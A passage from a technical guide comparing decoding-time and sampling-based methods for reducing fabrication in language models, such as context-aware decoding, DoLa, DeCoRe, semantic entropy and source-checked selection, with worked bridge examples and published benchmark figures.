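Now suppose that the bridge opened in 1987 and the model has learned this, but the passage misprints the year as 1991. The numbers are the same as before with the years swapped, so the misprint has probability 0.45 with the passage and 0.05 without it. Context-aware decoding raises it to 0.93, which makes the output more faithful to the passage but roughly doubles the chance of a false answer. Huang makes the general point that the token most dependent on the passage may be the wrong date.

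If the passage lacks the answer, the contrast does very little. The bridge's cost isn't in the passage, so "£40 million" may be about as likely with the passage as without it. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, and the model is about as likely to invent a cost as before.

Shi and colleagues shifted word probabilities toward the source with a strength of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions whose passage contradicts what the model has learned. One such question set, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in each passage with another name and counts the replacement as correct. LLaMA-30B's accuracy on it rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. On news summaries, the model's score from factKB, an automatic check of factual consistency, rose from 76.8 to 87.8. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, which had already been trained to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter version's accuracy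 rose from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent on NQ-Swap. On the original passages, whose questions it had seen in training, its accuracy fell from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent.

Following the source more closely can also make the text worse. Yang, Si and colleagues compared decoding methods on dialogues with accompanying background text in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*. With Llama 2 7B, context-aware decoding raised a judge's faithfulness rating from 86.9 to 90.4 per cent, but coherence with the conversation fell from 57.3 to 52.8, and a measure of using the background text without copying it fell from 30.0 to 21.7. Their method mixes the predictions made with and without the text instead of subtracting one from the other, and reranks the most likely tokens by their similarity to the text. It scored 90.8 per cent for faithfulness and 57.6 for coherence.

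### Contrasting later layers with earlier ones

A model computes each token in a stack of layers, each revising the result of the one before, and normally only the last layer's result becomes logits. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, use an earlier layer as the reference. Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" keeps a similar probability through all the layers, while "Olympia" gains probability in the later ones, so subtracting an early prediction favours "Olympia". At each token, DoLa works as follows:

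1. The program turns the results of several earlier layers into token probabilities.
2. It picks the layer whose probabilities differ most from the final layer's.
3. It drops every token with less than a tenth of the top token's final probability.
4. It scores the rest by the logarithm of final probability divided by earlier probability.

The score uses only the ratio, without the extra copy of the preferred prediction, so it depends more on the plausibility limit. An easy word such as "the" may have a probability near 1 in both layers, which makes its ratio near 1. Without the limit, a rare word with a larger ratio would score higher.

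DoLa's contrast between later and earlier layers isolates what the later layers add. That may be a fact, but Huang notes that it may equally be a mistake made with increasing confidence. DoLa doesn't need a source passage, so it aims for answers that are factually correct rather than faithful to a source. It adds only 1 to 8 per cent to decoding time because the earlier layers run anyway.

The best-known result is from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative from 31.7 to 49.1 per cent, but the share that were true fell from 62.5 to 56.4 per cent. The true share fell because refusals count as true but uninformative, and the reply "I have no comment" fell from 38.1 to 8.2 per cent of answers. Among the questions the model did answer, the error rate calculated from these figures fell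 from about 61 to 47 per cent. The smallest model, LLaMA-7B, hardly ever refused, and its true answers rose from 30.4 to 42.1 per cent, so DoLa did more than suppress refusals.

Chuang and colleagues also tried the original form of contrastive decoding, which uses a smaller model as the reference. With LLaMA-7B as the reference for LLaMA-33B, refusals rose to 62.7 per cent. They suspect that the larger model was better at following the prompt, which suggested "I have no comment" as a reply. Contrasting the two models isolates everything the larger one does better, including refusing.

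Later tests of DoLa have had mixed results. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) reran it on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The share of questions on which the model ranked the best answer first rose from 31.5 to 36.8 per cent for Gemma-7B and from 30.8 to 35.1 per cent for Mistral-7B, neither of which had been tuned for chat. For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, Lee, Park and colleagues report in *Uncertainty-Aware Contrastive Decoding* that the same measure fell from 37.6 to 33.0 per cent, although the share of probability on correct answers rose from 54.6 to 60.8 per cent. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DoLa made no useful difference to either measure. Instruction training may already achieve much of what DoLa did for older models, but none of these studies tests that directly.

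### Masking retrieval heads and adjusting the strength

*DeCoRe* (Gema, Jin and colleagues, 2024) builds a reference by disabling part of the model. Each layer contains attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and some specialise in copying from the prompt. The paper identifies these *retrieval heads* by hiding a fact in a long text and measuring how often each head copies it. It sets the output of the top-ranked heads to zero and uses this masked model as the reference. On the bridge passage, the masked model would have trouble finding "1987", so the contrast would raise the probability of that answer.

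DeCoRe isolates the contribution of the attention heads it masks, which is not quite the same as the contribution of the passage. Masking the heads may damage other abilities, and the heads also attend to the instruction and the answer so far. DeCoRe can therefore run without a passage, unlike context-aware decoding.

A fixed correction strength treats every token alike, including those the model already has right. DeCoRe instead sets the strength, α, to the entropy of the unmasked model's prediction. If that model gives the right year a probability of 0.45 and the wrong year 0.55, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). If the masked model gives them 0.05 and 0.95, the right year rises to 0.84. When the unmasked model's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is only 0.06, so the prediction hardly changes. This avoids needless changes to easy words, but it also leaves a confidently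 wrong year almost uncorrected.

The next table gives Gema and colleagues' results for Llama 3. The first two columns show accuracy when each question comes with its original passage and with a version in which the answer has been replaced.

| Model | Decoding | Original passages | Altered passages | Summary consistency (factKB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Greedy | 69.7% | 60.6% | 47.6 |
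| Llama 3 8B | Context-aware | 69.8% | 74.2% | 67.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | DoLa, later layers | 69.5% | 61.0% | 48.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | DeCoRe | 70.7% | 66.1% | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | Greedy | 71.1% | 76.1% | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | Context-aware | 71.8% | 84.7% | 65.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | DoLa, later layers | 70.4% | 75.3% | 60.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | DeCoRe | 72.7% | 79.8% | 65.5 |

Context-aware decoding had by far the largest effect on altered passages and almost none on the original ones. When passages mostly agree with what the model has learned, the gain on questions is probably too small to justify running the model a second time for every token. Summaries improved more, at least as measured by factKB. DeCoRe did slightly better on original passages, but its smaller version followed instructions on fewer prompts, 68.4 per cent against 70.2 per cent.

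Setting the contrast strength by entropy accounts for only part of DeCoRe's effect. With a fixed strength, Llama 3 8B scored 64.4 per cent on altered passages, compared with 66.1 per cent when entropy set it. Adjusting the strength matters more when contrasting two different models. Lee and colleagues weight each model by a confidence score that combines its current logits with those of the tokens already chosen. When they contrasted the 13-billion and 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models on TruthfulQA, a fixed contrast ranked the best answer first on 28.2 per cent of questions, while the larger model alone did so on 37.8 per cent. The weighted version reached 38.0 per cent, about the same as the larger model.

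### Adding an abstention branch

None of these methods includes a way for the model to abstain. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, add one by taking a weighted sum of the logits from three prompts: the question alone, the question with the passage, and a version with an instruction to abstain. The weights add up to 1. Like the other methods, this one compares the model's predictions with and without a source, but it mixes predictions instead of subtracting a bad one.

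To set the weights, the program also runs the first two prompts with placeholders for the question and passage, then measures how much the real text reduces the model's uncertainty. Suppose the question alone reduces entropy by a proportion m, and the question with the passage by c. The memory prompt gets a weight of m² / (m + c), the passage prompt gets c² / (m + c), and the abstention prompt gets the rest. For a question about the bridge's opening date, m might be 0.1 and c 0.8, which gives weights of 0.01, 0.71 and 0.28. For a question about its cost, both might be 0.1, and the abstention prompt would get 0.90. A prompt can still get a high weight if the model is confident in a misprint from the passage or a false memory.

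Kim and colleagues tested this on questions for which they had checked whether the model knew the answer and whether the passage contained it. About a quarter were unanswerable from either. The rounded rates below, for Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, follow from the published scores:

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage in the prompt | 50% | under 1% | 50% |
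| Prompt that permits abstention | 38% | 48% | 14% |
| Context-aware decoding | 48% | under 1% | 51% |
| Adaptive contrastive decoding | 62% | under 1% | 37% |
| Decoding with abstention | 52% | 30% | 18% |

Many of the passages were irrelevant, and context-aware decoding did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt. The abstention method answered 70 per cent of questions, against 52 per cent for the prompt that permits abstention, and about a quarter of the answers were wrong in both cases. It gave 14 more correct answers per hundred questions and about four more wrong ones. Roughly half of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered from memory or from the passage. Adaptive contrastive decoding, which adjusts the passage's influence according to uncertainty and has no abstention branch, gave ten more correct answers per hundred questions than the abstention method, but about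 twenty more wrong ones. The abstention branch is therefore worth having if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a correct one. It also needs up to five predictions for every token.

### Does the contrast cause the improvement?

A method can improve scores for reasons other than the one its designers give. The sharpest tests of whether the designers' explanation is right come from models that describe images, where contrastive decoding is popular. In *visual contrastive decoding*, the reference is the same model given a noisy copy of the image. The noise should make the model guess objects from learned associations, so subtracting the prediction it makes from the noisy copy should remove those guesses.

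Yin, Si and Wang (2025) disputed this in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*. They attributed the gains on yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image to a general shift toward one answer and to the plausibility limit, which makes sampling behave like greedy decoding.

In July 2026, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues went further in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* and replaced the contrastive adjustment with random numbers. They measured the mean and spread of a method's adjustments to the ten most likely tokens, then added random values with the same mean and spread to the logits instead. They kept the plausibility limit. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object missing from the image. Self-introspective decoding is a variant whose reference receives only the least informative parts of the image.

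| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Visual contrastive | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Random, matched to visual contrastive | 51.4 | – | – |
| Self-introspective | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Random, matched to self-introspective | 51.5 | – | – |
| Plausibility limit alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

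The random numbers contain no information about the image, yet they did at least as well as the real adjustments, so the improvement in captions from these two methods can't be evidence that the contrast identifies invented objects. The more likely cause is the plausibility limit, since the limit alone did better than either method on the two newer models and greedy decoding did best on all three. The result also doesn't mean that noise removes fabrications. The random numbers matched to visual contrastive decoding were small, so they probably left most of the model's preferences intact while the limit produced the improvement.

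Bendre and colleagues ran the random test on only one model, and with 500 captions the margin of error on each rate is around 4 points. But they found a similar pattern on yes-or-no questions. Adding one constant to every "yes" score gave 86.9 per cent accuracy, which was higher than greedy decoding (85.5) or any of the three contrastive methods they tested.

The closest thing to a defence of contrastive decoding is *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark that measures the contrast directly. The researchers gave models an image and five objects to choose from, and read the logits before any plausibility limit applied. They point out that a contrast helps if it raises the true object's logit by more than the false one's, even if it raises both. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, visual contrastive decoding favoured the true objects by that standard on only 41.6 per cent of questions,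 and accuracy fell from 71.1 to 69.2 per cent. Self-introspective decoding favoured them on 74.7 per cent and raised accuracy to 81.5. AvisC, which chooses its reference according to the model's attention to the image, favoured them on 98.3 per cent and raised accuracy to 83.1.

Bendre and colleagues argue that contrastive methods fail because they raise the probability of invented objects more often than they lower it. Their own data weaken this argument, since self-introspective decoding raised the probability of real objects by more on average than that of invented ones on all three models. It still produced more faulty captions than greedy decoding, so a contrast that favours real objects may not improve the finished text. The strength of the contrast also matters. When Chen and colleagues tripled it, AvisC improved to 87.2 per cent, but self-introspective decoding fell to 77.2 per cent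 because the stronger setting also amplified its mistakes.

Audio models provide some evidence that contrastive decoding improves on greedy decoding. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that the best contrastive method raised Qwen2.5-Omni's average on one benchmark from 69.6 to 82.7 per cent. Two other models gained little or nothing, and DoLa gave inconsistent results.

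The objection about greedy decoding doesn't apply to the main result for text. Shi and colleagues used greedy decoding both with and without the contrast on NQ-Swap, and their formula has no plausibility limit, so the rise from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent must come from the contrast. Their summarization results are harder to interpret because they sampled the summaries, and a contrast can sharpen the probabilities much as a lower temperature does. However, Llama 3's gains in summary consistency over greedy decoding suggest that sharpening isn't the whole explanation.

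A control experiment on newer text models also suggests that the choice of reference matters. *LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) studied models that pass each token through the same layers repeatedly, and contrasted the last pass with an earlier one. On GSM8K arithmetic problems, Ouro-1.4B scored 78.7 per cent with greedy decoding, 81.1 with this contrast, and 77.0 when the reference was instead a copy with random noise added to its internal values. Because these tasks test reasoning, the results show that a well-chosen reference can carry useful information but not that it reduces fabrication.

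A developer can run the same controls on a text model with little compute: greedy decoding, the plausibility limit without a contrast, and random adjustments of matching size. The results will depend on the mix of test passages, because context-aware decoding is likely to score very well on altered passages and may not help on unaltered ones.

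## Choosing among candidate answers by entropy and agreement

A developer can also sample several answers to the same question and compare them, without changing the model's probabilities. The model will usually give the same opening date each time if it finds the date in the bridge passage, but will often give different dates if it is guessing. Most comparison methods need only the text of the answers, so they work with hosted models whose logits are unavailable.

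The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several candidates from the same prompt, say ten, with enough randomness for them to differ. On hosted models that don't accept a temperature setting, the developer has to rely on the default randomness.
2. Score the candidates.
3. Return the best one if the scores pass a threshold chosen on the tuning questions. Otherwise, generate again or abstain.

Generating another batch of answers helps most when something changes, such as the model or the passages in the prompt, because the same model with the same prompt draws from the same probabilities as before.

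| Score | What it measures | What it scores | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | How widely the model spreads probability at each token, on average | One answer | Token probabilities |
| Group share | The share of samples that mean the same as this answer | One answer | Text only |
| Semantic entropy | How widely the samples spread over different meanings | The question | Text only, in its simplest form |
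| Minimum Bayes risk | The answer's average similarity to the samples | One answer | Text only |
| Source support | How well a source supports the answer's claims | One answer | Text and a source |

### Averaging entropy over tokens

Mean token entropy takes the entropy at each position and averages it over the first m tokens of an answer:

H = −(1/m) Σₜ Σ_w pₜ(w) ln pₜ(w)

Here pₜ(w) is the probability of token w at position t. The natural logarithm gives entropy in *nats*, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

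In *Beyond the Context Window*, Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026) use this score to decide when to regenerate an answer. Their system answers from a few retrieved passages and computes the mean entropy of the answer's first 30 tokens. If the mean exceeds 1.2 nats, the system discards the answer and gives the whole document collection to a second model that can read very long inputs. On 2,000 answers about financial filings, 94 per cent of those with entropy below 0.6 were supported, while 72 per cent of those above 1.8 contained fabrications. The relationship may be weaker on ordinary questions, because the researchers included misleading passages designed to raise entropy.

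The second attempt raised the score on LongBench v2 questions from 41.2 per cent with retrieval alone to 56.9 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent when every question went to the long-input model. The system sent only about 18 per cent of questions to that model and cut the average cost per question from 8.2 to 2.4 US cents.

Averaging entropy over all the tokens in an answer can hide a guess. In the earlier example without the passage, the year had an entropy of 1.80 bits, or about 1.25 nats. If the other 29 tokens average 0.05 nats, the mean is only 0.09 nats, even though the model is guessing the one fact the user asked for. Entropy can also be high when the model is sure of the year but could word the answer in several equally good ways, such as beginning with "The bridge", "It" or "According to the passage".

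### Grouping answers by meaning

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, removes differences in wording before measuring uncertainty. The program samples the answers and compares each pair with an entailment scorer. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other. Entropy is then computed over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(g) ln P(g)

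where P(g) is the share of samples in group g. Some versions weight the samples by their probabilities instead of counting them. Suppose the model answers the question about the bridge's opening year ten times:

| Group | Answers | Share | −P ln P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| 1991 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| 1986 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. It is the same for every answer in the table because it applies to the question as a whole. The program can use it to decide whether to answer, but needs a second score to choose which answer to give. The simplest is group share, which here selects "1987" with a share of 0.7. When the candidates are chains of thought and the program returns the most common final answer, the method is called *self-consistency*. Developers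 can also use semantic entropy as a reward in training, which the next section covers.

The result depends heavily on how the program groups the answers. "It opened on 14 May 1987" entails "It opened in 1987", but not the reverse. If four of the seven correct answers gave the full date and three gave only the year, a strict rule would split them, and the entropy would rise to 1.28 nats although no answer had changed its year. A scorer that is too lenient might group 1987 with 1991 because the sentences are otherwise identical, which would lower the entropy to 0.33 nats and hide most of the disagreement. A developer should therefore read some of the groups on the tuning questions before setting a threshold.

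Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of entropy. A model that names the right year 90 per cent of the time will produce ten identical correct answers in about 35 per cent of batches (0.9¹⁰), so the measured entropy can be zero even if the model sometimes answers differently.

Abdeen, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models using Diversion Decoding*, try to get a similar signal from two answers instead of many. The program records the greedy answer, then runs the question again, taking the next most likely token whenever the model is about to repeat that answer. Asked for the capital of France, the model kept returning to "Paris" through other wordings. Asked which US state last reintroduced alcohol after Prohibition, it moved from Mississippi to Utah after two rejections. A classifier trained on labelled trivia questions uses the number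 and probability of the rejected tokens to estimate whether the first answer is wrong. The method needs access to logits, and easy diversion only suggests an error. The model was easily diverted from Mississippi, even though that state did keep statewide prohibition longest, until 1966.

### When every answer is wrong in the same way

If all ten answers are "1991", the semantic entropy is 0 and the group share is 1, just as if all ten were "1987". The model can give the same wrong date every time when it has learned a false date, when the passage contains a misprint, or when the search step returns a passage about a different bridge. More samples won't help, because they repeat the same error.

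These confident errors limit what a threshold can achieve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Its samples agree completely on 70 of the 80 questions it gets right and 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. If the system answers only when the samples agree completely, coverage falls to 78 per cent and the error rate among answered questions falls from 20 to about 10 per cent. A stricter threshold cannot remove those eight errors, because their entropy is already zero.

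Catching errors that the model repeats across samples requires evidence from outside those samples. If the source passage gives 1987, a source-support checker should reject "1991" however often the model repeats it. If the passage misprints the year as 1991, the checker will approve the wrong year, and only a second source can reveal the error. When there is no source, a different model may give a different answer, though models trained on similar text can share a misconception.

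### Choosing the most representative answer

Group share works poorly for long answers, because two summaries hardly ever have exactly the same meaning. *Minimum Bayes risk* decoding gives credit for partial agreement. It treats the samples as stand-ins for the unknown right answer and returns the candidate that is most similar to them on average:

score(y) = (1/N) Σⱼ u(y, rⱼ)

Here y is the candidate, r₁ to r_N are the samples, and the *utility function* u measures how similar two texts are. Suppose the model gives three answers to the full bridge question:

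- A: It opened in 1987, and Ines Halvorsen designed it.
- B: It opened in 1987, and Ines Okafor designed it.
- C: It opened in 1991, and Ines Halvorsen designed it.

A vote on whole answers ends in a three-way tie. Let u be the fraction of the two facts that a pair of answers shares. If we count each answer's match with itself, A scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67, while B and C each score 0.50. The program returns A, although no other sample agrees with it completely. If u is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 for all others, the score equals the group share.

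Minimum Bayes risk still rewards popular errors. If most samples named Okafor, it would favour Okafor. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, therefore combine agreement with a check against the source:

final score = w × Z(agreement) + (1 − w) × Z(source support)

Z puts the two scores on the same scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The experiments used a w of 0.75 and 16 candidate summaries of each news article, each compared with 64 further samples. The utility function was MENLI, an entailment measure. Source support was measured with either FENICE or FIZZ, which both break a summary into separate facts and compare each with the article.

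The next table shows FIZZ scores with FENICE as the checker, so the reported measure played no part in the selection. The first two columns average the scores of three older summarisation models, BART, PEGASUS and T5. All candidates came from random sampling.

| Selection | Older models, CNN/DailyMail | Older models, XSum | Llama 3, CNN/DailyMail | Llama 3, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 16.9 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
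| Agreement alone | 47.3 | 26.2 | 24.7 | 21.4 |
| Source support alone | 55.8 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 27.4 |
| Both | 52.4 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 24.4 |

Checking candidates against the source gave the highest score in every column, and agreement alone did not improve Llama 3's results. Some of the checker's advantage may come from the similarity between FENICE and FIZZ. Adding agreement improved the MENLI score against human-written summaries, but selecting candidates by a measure usually raises their scores on that measure.

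The choice of baseline also matters. When the older models used a form of beam search on CNN/DailyMail, their summaries scored 68.4 without any selection, well above the best result from random samples, and selecting by both scores reduced this to 65.9. Human readers saw little difference between methods on 50 articles summarised by BART with beam search, rating factuality at 4.87 out of 5 for the combined method, 4.79 for ordinary decoding and 4.74 for agreement alone. The combined method generates 80 summaries and makes 1,024 comparisons for each article, which is a lot of computation for a gain of 0.08 points.

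### Building a summary from selected sentences

Choosing a whole summary means accepting its errors along with its good sentences. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, instead split several summaries into sentences and assemble a new summary from the best of them. Each sentence gets a utility, uᵢ, that combines its relevance with its support from the source. Each pair gets a redundancy score, Rᵢⱼ. In the general form of the method, the program looks for the set of at most B sentences with the highest value of:

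Σ uᵢ − α Σ Rᵢⱼ

where α sets the penalty for repetition. Suppose B is 2, α is 1, and the candidates for a summary of the bridge passage include these sentences:

| Sentence | Utility |
|---|---|
| The Kestrel Bridge opened on 14 May 1987. | 0.95 |
| The bridge opened in 1987. | 0.90 |
| Ines Halvorsen designed the bridge. | 0.85 |
| The bridge cost £40 million. | 0.30 |

The two sentences about the opening have the highest utilities, but with a redundancy of 0.9 they total only 0.95. The sentences giving the full date and the designer have a redundancy of 0.1 and total 1.70, so the program selects those. It then puts them in the order that the source covers them.

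The main experiments use a variant that rewards varied sets of sentences and fills the budget whenever there are enough of them. For Llama 3 8B on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, the support score from the checker MiniCheck rose from 60.5 to 83.2. For BART on single articles from CNN/DailyMail, the score rose only from 95.0 to 97.7. Overlap with the human-written summaries fell. On Multi-News, Llama 3's ROUGE-1 score, which counts shared words, dropped from 38.8 to 32.2, so the selected summaries may leave out information that the human writers included.

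Readers nevertheless preferred the selected summary in 61 of 100 comparisons and the ordinary one in 26. They rated the selected summary's consistency with the source at 4.47 out of 5, against 4.03 for the ordinary one. The largest difference was in conciseness, 4.22 against 3.33, so part of the preference may be for shorter summaries. Only one person judged each pair, so agreement between readers cannot be measured.

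Recombining sentences can also create an error that no single sentence contains. For example, "She also designed the city's main station" may be true of Halvorsen in its original summary, but if the program places it after a sentence about the bridge's first female engineer, "she" will refer to the wrong person. A developer should therefore resolve the pronouns in the finished summary and check it again, rather than rely on the scores for the separate sentences.

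### Branching where the model is uncertain

The methods so far require complete answers. A program can also compare alternatives while the model writes, which avoids the computation needed to finish answers that went wrong early.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) describes EDEN, a method that works like beam search but varies the number of continuations it tries. At each step, the program divides the entropy by its maximum possible value and multiplies the result by the branch limit to get the number of continuations, with a minimum of one. In the earlier table of four years, with a limit of five branches, the entropy is 0.45 of a possible 2 bits when the passage is in the prompt. This gives 1.1, so the program follows only "1987". Without the passage, the entropy is 1.80 bits, which gives 4.5, so the program tries all four years. It then returns the answer with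 the highest probability, adjusted for length.

The researchers tested EDEN on mathematics, code and science questions. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.2 3B.

| Decoding | GSM8K | MATH 500 | HumanEval (code) | SciBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.5% | 27.4% | 27.0% | 4.9% |
| Best of 5 | 78.2% | 28.2% | 27.0% | 5.2% |
| Majority vote of 5 | 78.7% | 30.8% | 19.6% | 4.1% |
| Beam search, width 3 | 81.5% | 29.2% | 28.8% | 6.9% |
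| EDEN | 80.5% | 32.8% | 31.3% | 7.4% |

Beam search explored 1,200 branches per question, while EDEN's average ranged from 598 on GSM8K to 1,018 on SciBench. EDEN is therefore mainly a form of beam search that uses less compute. Its lead on code is well within the margin of error of about 7 points. Majority voting did badly on code, probably because two correct programs seldom have the same text.

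None of these tests measures fabrication. EDEN may help less with fabrication because, like beam search, it searches for the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, and that answer may be wrong.

### Scoring fragments with Token-Guard

*Token-Guard* scores the text in small pieces and rewrites weak ones. Zhu, Rong and Luo (2026), in *Token-Guard*, use the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Each possible next token gets this score:

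0.6 × similarity to the average hidden state so far + 0.4 × token probability

The program drops tokens that score below 0.4 and joins the accepted ones into fragments. A fragment's score weights its token scores at 0.5, the smoothness of the change between consecutive hidden states at 0.3, and its similarity to the input at 0.2. The program keeps fragments that score at least 0.75 and discards those below 0.55. For fragments that score in between, it rewrites the weakest token and its two neighbours, up to three times. It then assembles the fragments into complete answers, scores those, and returns "cannot answer" if none is good enough after two rounds.

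Similarity is a weak test of whether a fact is right. Suppose "1987" and "1991" both have a similarity of 0.8, which is plausible because both are years. With probabilities of 0.93 and 0.046, they score 0.85 and 0.50. The wrong year, 1991, still passes the limit of 0.4 because it fits the sentence as well as the right one does.

Zhu and colleagues compared Token-Guard with chain-of-thought on seven question sets, most of which included passages. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer rather than how many of the answer's claims are supported.

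| Method | F1, Llama 3.1 8B | F1, Qwen3-8B | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 28.3 | 44.3 | – | – |
| Chain-of-thought | 34.6 | 45.1 | 777 | 9.7 s |
| Token-Guard | 51.0 | 54.0 | 12,113 | 113.3 s |

The token counts and times are averages per question over four of the sets. Token-Guard used about 16 times as many tokens as chain-of-thought, but the study doesn't compare it with a vote among 15 or 16 chains of thought, which would match its token budget. Token-Guard's prompts also contain instructions written for each set of questions, such as to give only numbers that appear in the passage. Removing these instructions lowered F1 by 12 points on the two sets where the researchers tried it. If the other methods didn't get the same instructions, some of Token-Guard's lead comes from its prompts.

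The gain from Token-Guard also depends on the model. On RAGTruth, whose passages are long, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 32.7 with chain-of-thought and 15.7 with Token-Guard. A 13-billion-parameter model scored 32.3 with chain-of-thought and 33.1 with Token-Guard.

### Searching with a classifier that reads the source

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) guides the search with a classifier that compares the partial answer with the source. The simplest version multiplies each token's probability by the classifier's estimate of the probability that the source will support the finished answer. Suppose the source passage is buried in a long prompt, and the model gives "1987" a probability of 0.45 and "1991" 0.55. If the classifier's estimates are 0.9 and 0.1, the products are 0.405 and 0.055, so "1987" gets 88 per cent of the total.

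A classifier trained on complete answers may misjudge unfinished ones, so Choi and colleagues train theirs to find where an answer goes wrong. If the year is wrong in "The Kestrel Bridge opened in 1991 after a long delay", every token before "1991" is labeled "supported", and "1991" and everything after it are labeled "unsupported". The classifier learns not to penalize the words before the error. The training examples need no human labels. Some pair a good answer with an unrelated source, and others cut an answer off partway and have a model fabricate the rest.

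KCTS then adds *Monte Carlo tree search*, which examines several continuations before it commits to a token:

1. Starting from the text so far, the program follows the most promising branch. It favours branches with good classifier scores, but also probable tokens that it has rarely tried.
2. At the end of the branch, it adds the model's most likely next tokens.
3. The classifier scores the new partial answer.
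4. The program passes that score back to every earlier token on the branch.

After a fixed number of rounds, the search adds the token it visited most often, then repeats from there. It can avoid an opening that looks safe but tends to lead to an unsupported claim. Choi and colleagues applied it to summaries and to conversations based on a document, and report that it did better than ChatGPT on some measures. It takes a lot of computation because the rounds repeat for every token. With 20 rounds per token, a 50-token answer needs about 1,000 calls to the classifier.

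### Resampling one sentence at a time

Sentence-level *rejection sampling* is simpler and needs only text. The model writes one sentence, a checker compares it with the source, and the program keeps it or discards it and asks for another. Later sentences build only on accepted ones. If a hosted model doesn't let a developer supply the opening words of an answer, the program puts the accepted sentences in the prompt and asks for the next one.

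The checker's error rates determine how well this works. The judge from the section on measurement catches 80 per cent of fabrications and wrongly flags 10 per cent of supported claims. If 30 per cent of the model's sentences are fabricated and each contains one claim, a checker with those error rates accepts 6 fabricated and 63 supported sentences out of every 100, so about 9 per cent of accepted sentences are fabrications. Cutting the rate from 30 to 9 per cent takes an average of 1.45 attempts per sentence, which is little extra generation for that reduction.

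If the user insists on a cost for the bridge and the source doesn't give one, every sentence that states a cost is a fabrication. The checker misses one in five fabrications, so there is a 67 per cent chance that it will accept at least one in five independent attempts. Repeated sampling in effect searches for a sentence that the checker wrongly accepts. The program should therefore stop after two or three rejections and write "not stated".

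### Uncertainty after the first fabrication

A long answer can contain confident errors that begin with an uncertain guess. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, examined how this happens in long answers that models wrote from memory. Most of the evidence comes from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and some comes from the Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, all run with reasoning off. Claude searched the web to decide whether each claim was supported.

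Token entropy rises sharply where the first unsupported claim begins and then drops almost at once. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.57 nats just before the claim and 1.39 at its first token, then settled at 0.63. In the four models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, half of the rise disappeared within 0.2 to 0.9 tokens. Once a model has written a wrong year, such as "1991", the words that follow can still be easy to predict.

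Chakrabarti compared this with a measure that uses a stronger model, Qwen3-14B. For each possible token x, the disagreement between the models is:

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln p*(x)

where p is the smaller model's probability and p* the stronger model's. The average of δ shows how far apart the two models are overall. Its variance, which Chakrabarti calls *risk*, shows how unevenly they disagree from one token to another. The average took about three tokens to fall halfway back, and the standard deviation took between 3.4 and 4.6. The stronger model thus continues to register a problem after the smaller model's own entropy has returned to normal, but only for a few more tokens.

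Fabrications also tend to come right after other fabrications. In Qwen3-8B's answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50 per cent of the claims following an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29 per cent of those following a supported one. For the smallest model, the figures were 80 and 74 per cent. The pattern persisted with greedy decoding on a smaller set of prompts, so lowering the temperature doesn't prevent it.

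The paper's title overstates this result. On one set of open-ended questions, about 11 per cent of Qwen3-32B's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer and about 28 per cent at the end. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 63 to about 72 per cent. The larger model's share grew much more in relative terms but remained far lower throughout.

### Lower semantic entropy on later fabrications

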